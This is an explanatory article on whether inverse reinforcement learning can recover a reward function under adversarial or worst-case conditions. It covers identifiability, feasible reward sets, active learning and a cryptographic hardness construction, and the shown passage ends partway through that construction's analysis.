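# Can inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward function in adversarial environments?

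## What does it mean to recover a reward function, and when is an environment adversarial?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total score. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and gave three algorithms for it.

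Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what they are optimising. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of a driver, who trades off speed, distance from the car in front and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They admit that they could not put numbers on these trade-offs themselves. A more ambitious use is to have AI systems learn human values, which nobody observes directly. Steinhardt and Evans note in a post on the method's pitfalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed this.

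Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that nothing in the environment is working against the inference. Whether the method can still recover a reward function in an adversarial environment depends heavily on what "recover" and "adversarial" mean, and researchers use both words to mean quite different things.

### A world with two rooms

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

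Suppose a house has a study and a kitchen. The state is the room the agent is in, and the actions are to stay or to go through the door. A system called the learner tries to infer the reward function of an agent called the teacher, and may later have to act in the teacher's place.

The model also needs a way of comparing rewards now with rewards later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, does this: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state is the expected discounted total,

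$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

and an optimal policy makes this as large as possible. Take away the reward function and what remains (rooms, door, discount) is the environment. A task is an environment together with any reward that belongs to that job in particular.

The learner now watches the teacher, who walks to the kitchen whenever she starts in the study and then stays there. Moving to the kitchen for good is worth $\gamma\,(R_{\text{kitchen}} - R_{\text{study}})/(1-\gamma)$ more than staying in the study, so her behaviour is optimal exactly when the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the study's. If the learner assumes she is acting optimally, it can infer only this inequality. Rewards of 0 for the study and 1 for the kitchen fit her behaviour, and so do 0 and 100. Even 3 and 3 fit, because a constant reward makes every behaviour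 optimal, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### What counts as recovery

The most demanding goal is identification, which means finding the reward function itself, up to differences that never change the best behaviour in any task. In the house, the learner must find the gap between the two rooms' rewards. It doesn't need to detect whether 5 has been added to both, because that never changes a decision. It does need to distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 100, because the best behaviour in some tasks depends on the size of the gap.

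The size of the gap matters when the task changes. If a new task gives a reward of 10 per step for work done in the study, a teacher with a gap of 1 stays at the desk, while one with a gap of 100 still goes to the kitchen. A learner that has only watched the original house cannot tell which to do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bases its set-up on splitting the teacher's reward into a part that stays the same across tasks and a part specific to each one. For example, a person getting coffee, driving to work or talking to colleagues has a different aim each time but the same concern for health, money and the law.

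Acting well in new tasks is therefore a separate goal. One way to measure success at it is a mistake bound, which limits how often the learner can do noticeably worse than the teacher would have done. Identification is sufficient for this, at least when the learner knows how each new environment works, because it can then compute a near-optimal policy for any task. But identification isn't necessary. Suppose the learner knows that the gap lies between 1 and 100, and every job that turns up pays either less than 1 or more than 100. The learner will choose correctly every time without finding out exactly what the gap is.

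The least demanding goal is low regret once the learner takes over. Regret is the reward lost compared with acting optimally for the teacher's true reward function. In the original house, the learner can get zero regret by copying the teacher, without inferring anything about rewards.

Abbeel and Ng turned a version of this observation into a theorem. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, $\phi(s)$ might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane, and $w$ holds the unknown weights, whose sizes add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner finds a policy whose feature totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's totals $\mu_E$, then

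$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

for every permitted $w$. The learner doesn't need to know which $w$ is the true one, because it does about as well as the teacher under all of them.

In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the collection. It stops when the margin drops to $\varepsilon$, at which point a suitable mixture of the collected policies has the required feature totals. The algorithm uses the weights only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng state that it may never find the teacher's actual reward function. The number of demonstrations sufficient for the method depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of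 states.

This result measures the learner only against the teacher, so a learner that matches a clumsy teacher has the same regret. The guarantee also holds only for the environment in which the demonstrations took place. In the house with the paid job, a learner that perfectly copies the old behaviour still goes to the kitchen, regardless of what the teacher would now prefer.

### What counts as adversarial

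In "adversarial inverse reinforcement learning", the word "adversarial" describes the training method, not the environment. The algorithm, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains a discriminator to tell the teacher's recorded behaviour from the learner's, while the learner trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "adversarial methods" in the same sense.

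In the mildest kind of hostile environment, an opponent picks the tasks but can't change how the environment works. Amin and colleagues study this case. The learner can't be guaranteed to identify the reward function, because the opponent can keep setting the same task, which reveals nothing new after the first demonstration. But repeating a task does no harm, since the learner can copy the teacher after that demonstration. To make the learner fail, the opponent has to set a task where the learner doesn't know what the teacher would do, and the correction that follows gives the learner information about the reward. The opponent therefore has trouble causing failures while also keeping the learner from learning.

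Recovering a reward function is harder when the environment reacts to the players or contains other agents with their own interests. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger choosing patrols and a poacher choosing where to hunt. The ranger learns from the poacher's choices, against the poacher's wishes. In their model, the poacher's probability of choosing a site $b$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta\,\bar r(b))$, where $\bar r(b)$ is the site's reward to the poacher averaged over the ranger's patrols and $\eta$ measures how sharply the poacher favours better options.

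Only that average affects the behaviour. Take an invented case with two sites, north and south, and a ranger who splits the time evenly between them. One poacher earns 4 at a site with no ranger and 0 at a site with one. Another earns 2 anywhere and ignores rangers. Against the even split, both average 2 at each site, so both hunt in the north half the time, and no number of records can distinguish them. If the ranger then stays in the north, the first poacher shifts to the south and the second carries on as before. Bergerault and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be a problem even when the leader needs only a reward good enough to plan with, not the exact one. In some games, if the leader observes behaviour under only one policy, whichever it is, no algorithm can guarantee with probability above one half that its loss falls below a certain fixed amount. Their own algorithm avoids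 this by varying the policy, and its loss shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of interactions.

The poacher merely has different aims from the ranger, but a harsher variant adds an agent that gains exactly when the teacher loses. The teacher then has to randomise wherever that agent could exploit a habit, as a penalty taker does, so an observer learns less from her choices about what she wants.

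Finally, the environment may contain traps, or may corrupt what the learner sees. A trap is a situation that causes a large, irreversible loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two rooms. The agent starts in a room where it gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to the other room and gets 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Suppose the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and picks *a* on the first step with probability $p$. It then loses everything with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in at least one environment the agent expects to lose about half or more of the total reward, whatever it learns later.

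This agent may know the reward function exactly (1 in the good room, 0 in the bad one), but it lacks knowledge of the door. Identifying the reward function is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for low regret.

Corrupted observations cause errors earlier, when the learner infers the reward function. If the labels on the learner's kitchen and study cameras have been swapped, a teacher who likes the kitchen looks exactly like one who likes the study. Watching the teacher for longer then only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

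### Guarantees against the worst case

Theorists often use an adversary to mean "for every environment", so these examples don't require anyone who wants the learner to fail. Amin and colleagues, for instance, have nature choose the tasks and describe it as "allowed to be adversarial for the purpose of the analysis". A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds in every environment of a stated class. A convenient way to test one is to imagine an enemy who knows the algorithm and picks the environment where the algorithm does worst.

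The alternative is an average-case, or Bayesian, guarantee, which bounds the average regret over a range of environments, weighted by how likely each one is. Regret in a single environment can still be much higher than the average. For example, an average regret of 0.01 over 20 equally likely environments could mean a regret of 0.2 in one of them and zero in the other 19. Kosoy's main theorem is a Bayesian bound over a finite number $N$ of hypotheses. She notes that it implies a worst-case bound that is larger by a factor of $N$, because all the regret could fall on one hypothesis.

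Whether a useful worst-case guarantee is possible depends on the class of environments the agent might face. Kosoy's two trap environments are enough to rule one out for an agent acting alone. The standard ways around this narrow the class or relax the performance measure, by assuming there are no traps or by letting the world reset at intervals so that no mistake is permanent. This type of impossibility result requires only one bad environment for each algorithm, so it does not establish how common such environments are.

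### Too little information, or too little time

A learner can fail for two separate reasons. The first is an information limit, as with the ranger who keeps a fixed patrol. Two different rewards produce the same data, so even an infinitely fast computer couldn't tell them apart. The ranger needs a different observation, such as the poacher's response to a new patrol. The second is a computation limit, where the data determine the answer but working it out would take too long.

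A method conventionally takes "too long" if it does not run in polynomial time, as Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Let $n$ be the size of a problem, such as the number of digits in the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, or a million for thousand-digit numbers. A method that needs $2^n$ steps is exponential, and Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer gets through $2^{1000}$ cases. He concedes that the distinction is a bit crude, since $1.00000001^n$ steps would be quicker in practice than $n^{10000}$. But polynomial time has matched "feasible" often enough that researchers are comfortable with it.

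Running multiplication backwards gives the standard example of the gap. The product of two large primes determines both of them completely, and anyone with unlimited time can find them by trying every divisor. Yet the fastest known factoring methods need more than polynomial time, and most of the cryptography on the internet rests on the belief that no fast one exists. (It is a belief. Nobody has proved it.)

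Suppose a sign in the study shows the product of two large primes, and one binary digit of the smaller prime determines whether the teacher prefers the kitchen or the study. The sign determines that bit, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute it from the sign. In this house, the learner could still find the answer by watching where the teacher goes. The cryptographic counterexample to inverse reinforcement learning rules this out too, with an environment in which the teacher's best behaviour depends on the bit but looks random to any observer limited to polynomial time.

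## How much can even a perfect teacher's behaviour reveal?

A learner can't determine a teacher's reward function from a single task. This is true even if the teacher never makes a mistake and shows her whole policy, and the learner has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the environment works.

The reason lies in the conditions that make a policy optimal, which Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Write $\theta$ for the teacher's own reward, one number per state, and keep $R$ for any reward that a particular task adds. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when she follows policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the table when she takes action $a$ instead. In the form that *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives, $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

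$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\theta \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\theta$ is the value of each state under her policy. The condition therefore means she can't gain by taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$. In the house with a study and a kitchen, all these inequalities reduce to the one the learner found before, that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the study's.

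The right-hand side is always zero, so the learner in the house could not rule out either a constant reward or a gap of 100.

Watching the teacher in more environments doesn't rule out a constant reward, which is the same for every outcome. A teacher with this reward is indifferent between all outcomes, so she may do anything, including exactly what a teacher with strong preferences would do. A method that always recognised indifferent teachers would therefore misjudge some teachers who have preferences. Amin and Singh define the problem so that a method has to be right only about teachers who prefer some outcomes to others.

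Other ambiguities do go away with more environments. Amin and Singh describe a grid of squares in which the teacher always takes a shortest path to square *x*. She may value only *x*, or she may also value square *y* a little less and pass through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls distinguishes these two explanations. In one new layout, her route shows that she values *y*. In another, she heads for *y* whenever *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, so the learner can infer roughly how much she values *y* relative to *x*.

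### When two rewards count as the same

Even a perfect teacher's behaviour cannot distinguish two reward functions that always have the same optimal policies. Amin and colleagues call reward functions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ behaviourally equivalent if $\theta + R$ and $\theta' + R$ have the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward $R$. They prove that two reward functions are equivalent if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state.

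Each policy divides the teacher's discounted time among the states in shares that add up to 1. Adding $c$ to every state's reward therefore adds exactly $c$ to the average reward of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

For the other direction, suppose $\theta - \theta'$ is not constant, so it is lower in some state $i$ than in some other state $j$. Let the task reward be $R = -\theta'$. A teacher with reward $\theta'$ then has a total reward of zero in every state, so every policy is optimal for her. A teacher with reward $\theta$ has a total reward of $\theta - \theta'$. In an environment where the teacher can either stay in $i$ or move to $j$ for good, the teacher with reward $\theta$ will always move, while staying is just as good for the teacher with reward $\theta'$. The two sets of optimal policies differ, so the rewards are not equivalent.

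This is a finer distinction than Amin and Singh drew a year earlier, in a setting where tasks had no rewards of their own. There, $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$ counted as the same reward because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. A known task reward fixes the scale. It can also rule out a constant reward, since a teacher who turns down 10 per step to work in the study is not indifferent between the rooms.

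### Seven demonstrations

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner allowed to choose the tasks can quickly recover the reward, up to that harmless constant, by running a binary search on all the states at once.

Because the constant is arbitrary, we can choose one state as a reference and set its reward to 0. We assume every other state's reward lies between $-1$ and 1. The learner builds an environment where the teacher, in each of these other states, can either stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there. It also chooses a task reward $R(s)$ for each state, which is 0 in the reference state. Staying in $s$ earns $\theta(s) + R(s)$ per step and leaving earns 0, so $\theta(s) \ge -R(s)$ if the teacher stays and $\theta(s) \le -R(s)$ if she leaves.

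Take a state whose true reward is 0.3. In the first task, $R(s) = 0$ and the teacher stays, so the true reward is between 0 and 1. In the second, $R(s) = -0.5$ and she leaves, so it is between 0 and 0.5. In the third, $R(s) = -0.25$ and she stays, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the interval. After seven, the interval is 0.296875 to 0.3125, and its midpoint is within 0.005 of the true reward.

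The interval starts with length 2 and has length $2/2^n$ after $n$ demonstrations, so the midpoint is off by at most $1/2^n$. Six demonstrations guarantee an error of at most about 0.016, and seven bring it below 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner sets a separate $R(s)$ for each state and gets a separate answer from each. With a thousand states, the learner gets answers to 6,993 yes-or-no questions from seven demonstrations.

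This result depends heavily on its definition of "demonstration", which is the full division of the teacher's time among the states, from every starting state. A learner that saw only one run at a time would get an answer for only the state where that run began. The search also relies on the teacher never making a mistake, since one wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half of the interval.

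The learner in the earlier version by Amin and Singh doesn't need task rewards and changes only what the actions do. It first finds the teacher's best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which she chooses between two states at a time. In every remaining state, it then offers her a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until it finds the point where she switches. With 1,024 states, this takes at most 26 experiments to get within 0.01, on a scale where the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1. Amin and Singh call this learner an "omnipotent experimenter" and consider its powers unrealistic. For a learner limited to certain environments, they suggest always choosing the one guaranteed to narrow the range of possible rewards the most. They tested this approach on ten-by-ten mazes with a top reward of 10.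 Even the best single maze they tried for comparison left an error above 5.

### What a fixed environment leaves out

An opponent who picks the tasks can prevent all this by repeating the same one. But an environment can also block identification even when the learner sets the task rewards. Suppose the teacher spends a third of her time asleep in the house's bedroom, whatever else she does. The bedroom's reward then adds the same amount to the value of every plan she could make, so under any task reward she would behave the same whether she loved the bedroom or hated it.

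Amin and colleagues state this in terms of directions. Each available plan has a vector $x$ of the shares of time it spends in each state. If some direction $v$ has the same product $v \cdot x$ for every plan, the learner may never recover the part of $\theta$ that lies along $v$. In the extreme case all the vectors are equal, so the teacher has no influence over where she spends her time and her behaviour reveals nothing. The harmless constant added to every state's reward is another instance, since the shares always add up to 1. The bedroom's reward does matter, because the learner will have to guess it if a later task lets the teacher decide how much to sleep.

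For a fixed environment to suffice, then, the plans must differ in every direction. Amin and colleagues measure this by a number they call the spread. Drop the reference state, put the vectors of $K$ plans side by side in a matrix $X$, and subtract the average vector from each. With $d$ states left, the spread is the $d$-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the plans vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is above zero, then some sequence of task rewards leads the learner to an estimate $c$ with

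$$\max_s |c(s) - \theta(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of loss that counts as a mistake.

For example, suppose a teacher has a house with a study, a kitchen and a garden, and can spend all her time in any one of them. With the study as the reference, the spread is about 0.58, so the error in each room's reward is at most about $1.7\,\varepsilon$. If the garden is locked most of the day, so that the garden plan puts her there only 1% of the time and in the study for the rest, the spread drops to about 0.007 and the bound rises to about $141\,\varepsilon$. Identification is still possible in principle, but a small loss is now compatible with a large error in the garden's reward.

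In the proof, the learner sets the task reward to minus its current estimate, so every plan looks equally good to it. If the estimate is badly off, the true values of two plans must differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the learner can pick a bad one and get a correction. The ellipsoid algorithm, which is used when an adversary chooses the tasks, limits the number of such mistakes. However, the theorem assumes that the learner breaks ties by picking the bad plan. The number of tasks also grows roughly with the square of the number of states, whereas the binary search needed seven tasks however many states there were.

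### Keeping every reward that fits

Often nobody can arrange new tasks, so the learner has to work with the behaviour it has. Older methods used a rule of thumb to pick one reward from the many that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues with instead computing the whole set of compatible rewards, which they call the feasible set, and postponing the choice. Each new observation adds a constraint and can only shrink the set. In the original house, the set contains every reward with a gap of at least 0 between kitchen and study. If the teacher also turns down a job in the study at 10 per step, only rewards with a gap of at least 10 remain.

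The learner may be unable to recover even this set if it doesn't know how the environment works. Suppose the house has a door that nobody opens in the recordings. A teacher who values the cellar at 5 and the kitchen at 1 would have used the door if it led to the cellar, but not if it led to a cupboard, so whether those values fit the recordings depends on where the door leads. More recordings of the same kind won't show this. Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim to recover two sets that can be determined from data: the rewards that fit wherever the door leads, and the rewards that fit for at least one place it might lead. The true feasible set contains the first set and lies within the second.

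Adding more teachers, even poor ones, can also narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. They prove that even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if their behaviour is varied enough, every remaining reward makes the ideal behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

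A known limit on someone's errors can supply information that perfect behaviour lacks. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the study loses 9 times the gap in reward between the rooms. If somebody stays there and the learner knows that they lose at most 45 in total, the gap is at most 5. The perfect teacher's walk to the kitchen set no upper limit on the gap. The learner has to get the 45 from somewhere, though. The constant reward also remains possible, because it makes every demonstrator perfect, and Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it.

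A feasible set is guaranteed to contain the true reward if the assumptions behind it hold. As the paid job showed, this may not settle what to do in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Some plan with any reward from the set, which may not be the true one, some choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and others choose the policy with the smallest average loss.

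The same job shows how these differ. Suppose the learner has seen only the original house, assumes the gap is between 0 and 100, and must act in a house where work in the study gives a reward of 10 per step. Going to the kitchen is worth $9 \times (\text{gap} - 10)$ more than staying.

- A learner that happens to pick a gap of 1 stays in the study, and loses 810 if the truth is 100.
- Going to the kitchen can cost at most 90, when the gap is 0, so a learner guarding against the worst case goes there.
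- If all gaps are equally likely, the average is 50, and a learner minimising its average loss also goes to the kitchen.

If the assumed upper limit is 15 instead of 100, a learner can lose at most 45 by staying and the average gap is 7.5, so both careful learners stay in the study. The teacher's behaviour gives no evidence about which limit is right.

Feasible sets are unbounded, so both careful approaches have to limit them, and Lazzati and Metelli note that the effect of choosing one limit over another is unclear. They also show that treating all rewards between $-1$ and 1 as equally likely makes some policies likelier than others before any of the teacher's behaviour is observed. Their own weighting removes this bias. Planning is then simple because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average value is the optimal policy for the average reward (the "centroid").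 This is a sensible way to choose a policy when the true reward is unknown, but it adds no information about the teacher.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the uninformativeness of data for a given use as the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve, given the feasible set. In the paid-job house, it is 90 if the limit is 100 and the learner must settle on one of the two rooms. The same data can have an uninformativeness of zero for copying the teacher in the old house. If the uninformativeness is too high for the intended use, the learner needs either more feedback or a weaker guarantee.

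### Choosing where to ask

Giving more feedback takes the teacher's time, so some researchers have recently studied which demonstrations are worth requesting. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues keep the environment the same and let the learner choose where each demonstration starts. They find that learning the reward and learning to act well call for different requests. Once the learner has established that one action is worse than another, it can stop requesting demonstrations to compare them if the goal is only to act well, but recovering the reward may still require finding out how much worse the action is.

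Bajgar and colleagues also show that an earlier method, which requested demonstrations from wherever the teacher's actions were hardest to predict, can fail completely. If two actions are equally good and the teacher picks between them at random, the choice never becomes predictable, and the learner may keep requesting demonstrations from the same useless spot. Their own method instead chooses the starting point where a demonstration should reveal most about where the learner's policy is making errors that lose a lot of reward.

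*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose among environments with different dynamics, which is closer to what Amin and Singh had in mind. The teacher is slightly random in a known way, like the poacher in the hunting example. This helps because a strictly optimal teacher reveals only which action is better, while a slightly random one also reveals how much better it is. If she takes the better of two actions 73% of the time, and the known sharpness of her choices is 1, the learner can work out that the action is worth about 1 more than the other. A single environment still leaves some ambiguity, because an action's appeal may come from its own reward or from the rewards it leads to. Villin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity.

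Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations in whichever environment has the most information about the reward left to learn. After this first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

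In a simulation with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple rotation did with 100. The proof covers only the slower version with both phases. The faster version often chose unsolvable mazes. With every goal walled off, the teacher wandered about evenly, which showed the learner that all the squares the teacher could reach were worth the same to her. The advantage depends on which environments are available, though. On sets of ten random environments that all differed from one another about equally, choosing carefully was hardly better than rotation.

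The bedroom problem comes back when the learner has to act in an environment outside the available set. Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss there has two terms. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal, so reducing it requires a different set of environments rather than more demonstrations.

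## How can an environment hide the reward from a learner that only watches?

The learners in the last section failed because their data fitted more than one reward function. Vanessa Kosoy's post *IRL is hard* describes a game in which the data fit only one, and the learner still can't find it. The teacher's reward function depends on a single unknown bit. The learner knows the rules and knows that the teacher plays as well as any polynomial-time player can. One recorded episode contains enough information to determine the bit, but if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can use the recordings to guess it noticeably better than chance.

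The game uses two ideas from cryptography: scrambling that only a key holder can undo, and a way of extracting one well-hidden bit from a scrambled string.

### Trapdoor permutations

A trapdoor permutation turns each string of $n$ bits into a string of $n$ bits, with no two giving the same result, and comes with a public key $b$ and a private key $v$. Anyone with $b$ can quickly scramble a string $x$ into $y = e(x, b)$, and anyone with $v$ can quickly recover $x = d(y, v)$. Without $v$, recovering $x$ is infeasible. In *Lecture 15 & 16* of a graduate cryptography course, Quach and Zirdelis (2017) define "infeasible" to mean that every polynomial-time method recovers a randomly chosen $x$ with only negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every positive integer $k$, it eventually drops below $1/n^k$ as $n$ grows.

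The best-known candidate is RSA. In a toy version, the public key (33, 3) means raising a number to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 4 becomes 64, which leaves 31. The private key is the exponent 7, and raising 31 to the seventh power leaves 4 again. Finding the 7 requires the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Multiplying the public exponent by 7 gives $3 \times 7 = 21$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, so their products are much harder to factor than 33.

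Quach and Zirdelis point out that fast factoring would break RSA, but that RSA might be breakable even if factoring is hard. They also describe a second candidate, based on squaring, and undoing it is provably as hard as factoring. In 2017 they knew of very few candidates, all of which relied on factoring.

### A bit that stays hidden

Scrambling a string can leave part of it readable. Suppose a permutation scrambles the second half of each string and leaves the first half alone. Recovering the whole string is still infeasible, but anyone can read its first bit. Kosoy's game therefore needs a bit that stays hidden under every trapdoor permutation.

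The environment can hide the reward using a parity. For two binary strings $t$ and $x$ of the same length, let $t \cdot x$ be 0 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, $110 \cdot 101 = 1$ because both strings have a 1 in just one position, the first, while $111 \cdot 101 = 0$ because both have a 1 in two positions. Unless $x$ is all zeros, exactly half of all strings $t$ of that length give a parity of 1.

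Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that if a function is hard to undo, no polynomial-time method given the scrambled $x$ and a random $t$ can predict the bit $t \cdot x$, called a hard-core bit, with probability noticeably above one half. Their proof shows how to turn any successful predictor into a method for recovering $x$.

*Lecture 5* of an MIT cryptography course (Kalai, 2025) starts with a perfect predictor, which makes recovering $x$ easy. The predictor's answers for $t = 100$, $010$ and $001$ are the three bits of $x$, in order.

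A predictor that is right for seven in eight choices of $t$ might be wrong about exactly those strings. But we can pick a random $t$ and query the predictor twice, once on $t$ and once on $t$ with its first bit flipped. If both answers are right, they differ exactly when the first bit of $x$ is 1. Both are right at least three quarters of the time, so repeating this with fresh random strings and taking the majority result almost certainly gives the first bit. We can recover the other bits the same way.

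The hard case is a predictor that is barely better than chance, because combining two of its answers destroys most of its advantage. We therefore use the predictor for only one of the two answers and guess the other. This takes thousands of correct parities, too many to guess separately, but if we know the parities of $x$ with two strings, we also know its parity with their bitwise sum. Seventeen random strings can be combined in 131,071 ways, so seventeen correct guesses give us 131,071 correct parities. For a predictor that is right 51% of the time, the bound in *Notes for Lecture 14 v0.9* (Trevisan, 2002) shows that a majority vote over that many combinations is right about 98% of the time. We can try all $2^{17}$ sets of guesses and check each resulting candidate for $x$ by scrambling it and comparing the result with $y$.

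A predictor may have an advantage on only some strings $x$, so the method doesn't always work. Trevisan shows that a predictor with success probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ gives a method that recovers a random $x$ with probability at least $\varepsilon/4$. The running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is slow but polynomial.

### One episode of the game

The unknown bit is $\alpha$. The teacher knows it, and the learner initially considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The environment consists of two programs: a Gamemaster, which also knows $\alpha$, and an Adversary, which tries to minimize the teacher's reward. Everyone, including the learner, can read what the teacher and the Gamemaster post. An episode has six steps.

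1. The Gamemaster generates two pairs of keys, $(b_1, v_1)$ and $(b_2, v_2)$, and posts the public keys $b_1$ and $b_2$.
2. The Adversary privately sends the Gamemaster a string $s$ of $2n$ bits, a bit $g$, and a number $h$ that is 1 or 2.
3. The teacher posts two strings $y_1$ and $y_2$ of $n$ bits each.
4. The Gamemaster unscrambles these into $x_1$ and $x_2$ and tosses a fair coin $\beta$. If $\beta = 0$, it picks random strings $t_1$ and $t_2$ for which both parities, $t_1 \cdot x_1$ and $t_2 \cdot x_2$, equal $1 - \alpha$. If $\beta = 1$, it picks random strings for which the two parities differ. It posts $t_1$ and $t_2$.
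5. The teacher posts a string $x$ and a number $i$ that is 1 or 2.
6. The Gamemaster posts $s$, $g$ and $h$.

The teacher's reward is a sum of three terms, $r = r_1 + r_2 + r_3$. Kosoy recommends ignoring the Adversary on a first reading and looking only at the first term,

$$r_1 = \mathbf{1}[e(x, b_i) = y_i]\,\bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}[t_i \cdot x = \alpha]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

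The first factor means the teacher earns nothing unless $x$ scrambles to the string $y_i$ that she posted earlier. Only one string scrambles to each $y_i$, so by posting $y_1$ and $y_2$ she commits to $x_1$ and $x_2$ before she learns $t_1$ and $t_2$. In step 5 she discloses either $x_1$ or $x_2$. She earns 1 for that, and 1 more if the disclosed string has parity $\alpha$.

She can therefore do as well as possible by choosing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at random, posting them scrambled, and computing both parities when $t_1$ and $t_2$ arrive. If one string has parity $\alpha$, she discloses it. Otherwise she discloses one at random.

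In one example, the strings have three bits, with $\alpha = 1$, $x_1 = 101$ and $x_2 = 011$. If $\beta = 1$, the Gamemaster might post $t_1 = t_2 = 100$. Then $t_1 \cdot x_1 = 1$ and $t_2 \cdot x_2 = 0$, so the teacher discloses $x_1$ and earns 2. If $\beta = 0$, the Gamemaster might post $t_1 = 010$ and $t_2 = 100$. Both parities are then 0, so neither string can earn her the bonus. She tosses a coin to choose which string to disclose and earns 1. The average of $r_1$ over the two cases is $3/2$, and no other strategy does better.

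(The all-zero string needs a special rule. Its parity is 0 with every $t$, so a teacher with $\alpha = 0$ could choose it and always get the bonus. The post doesn't exclude it, but the Gamemaster could refuse to pay for it, and a teacher who picks long strings at random will practically never hit it.)

### What the learner sees

The learner sees the string that the teacher discloses and can compute its parity. It can't compute the parity of the other string, which it has seen only in scrambled form. There are four cases:

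| $\alpha$ | Parities of the two strings | Disclosed parity | Undisclosed parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal ($\beta = 0$) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | different ($\beta = 1$) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | equal ($\beta = 0$) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | different ($\beta = 1$) | 1 | 0 |

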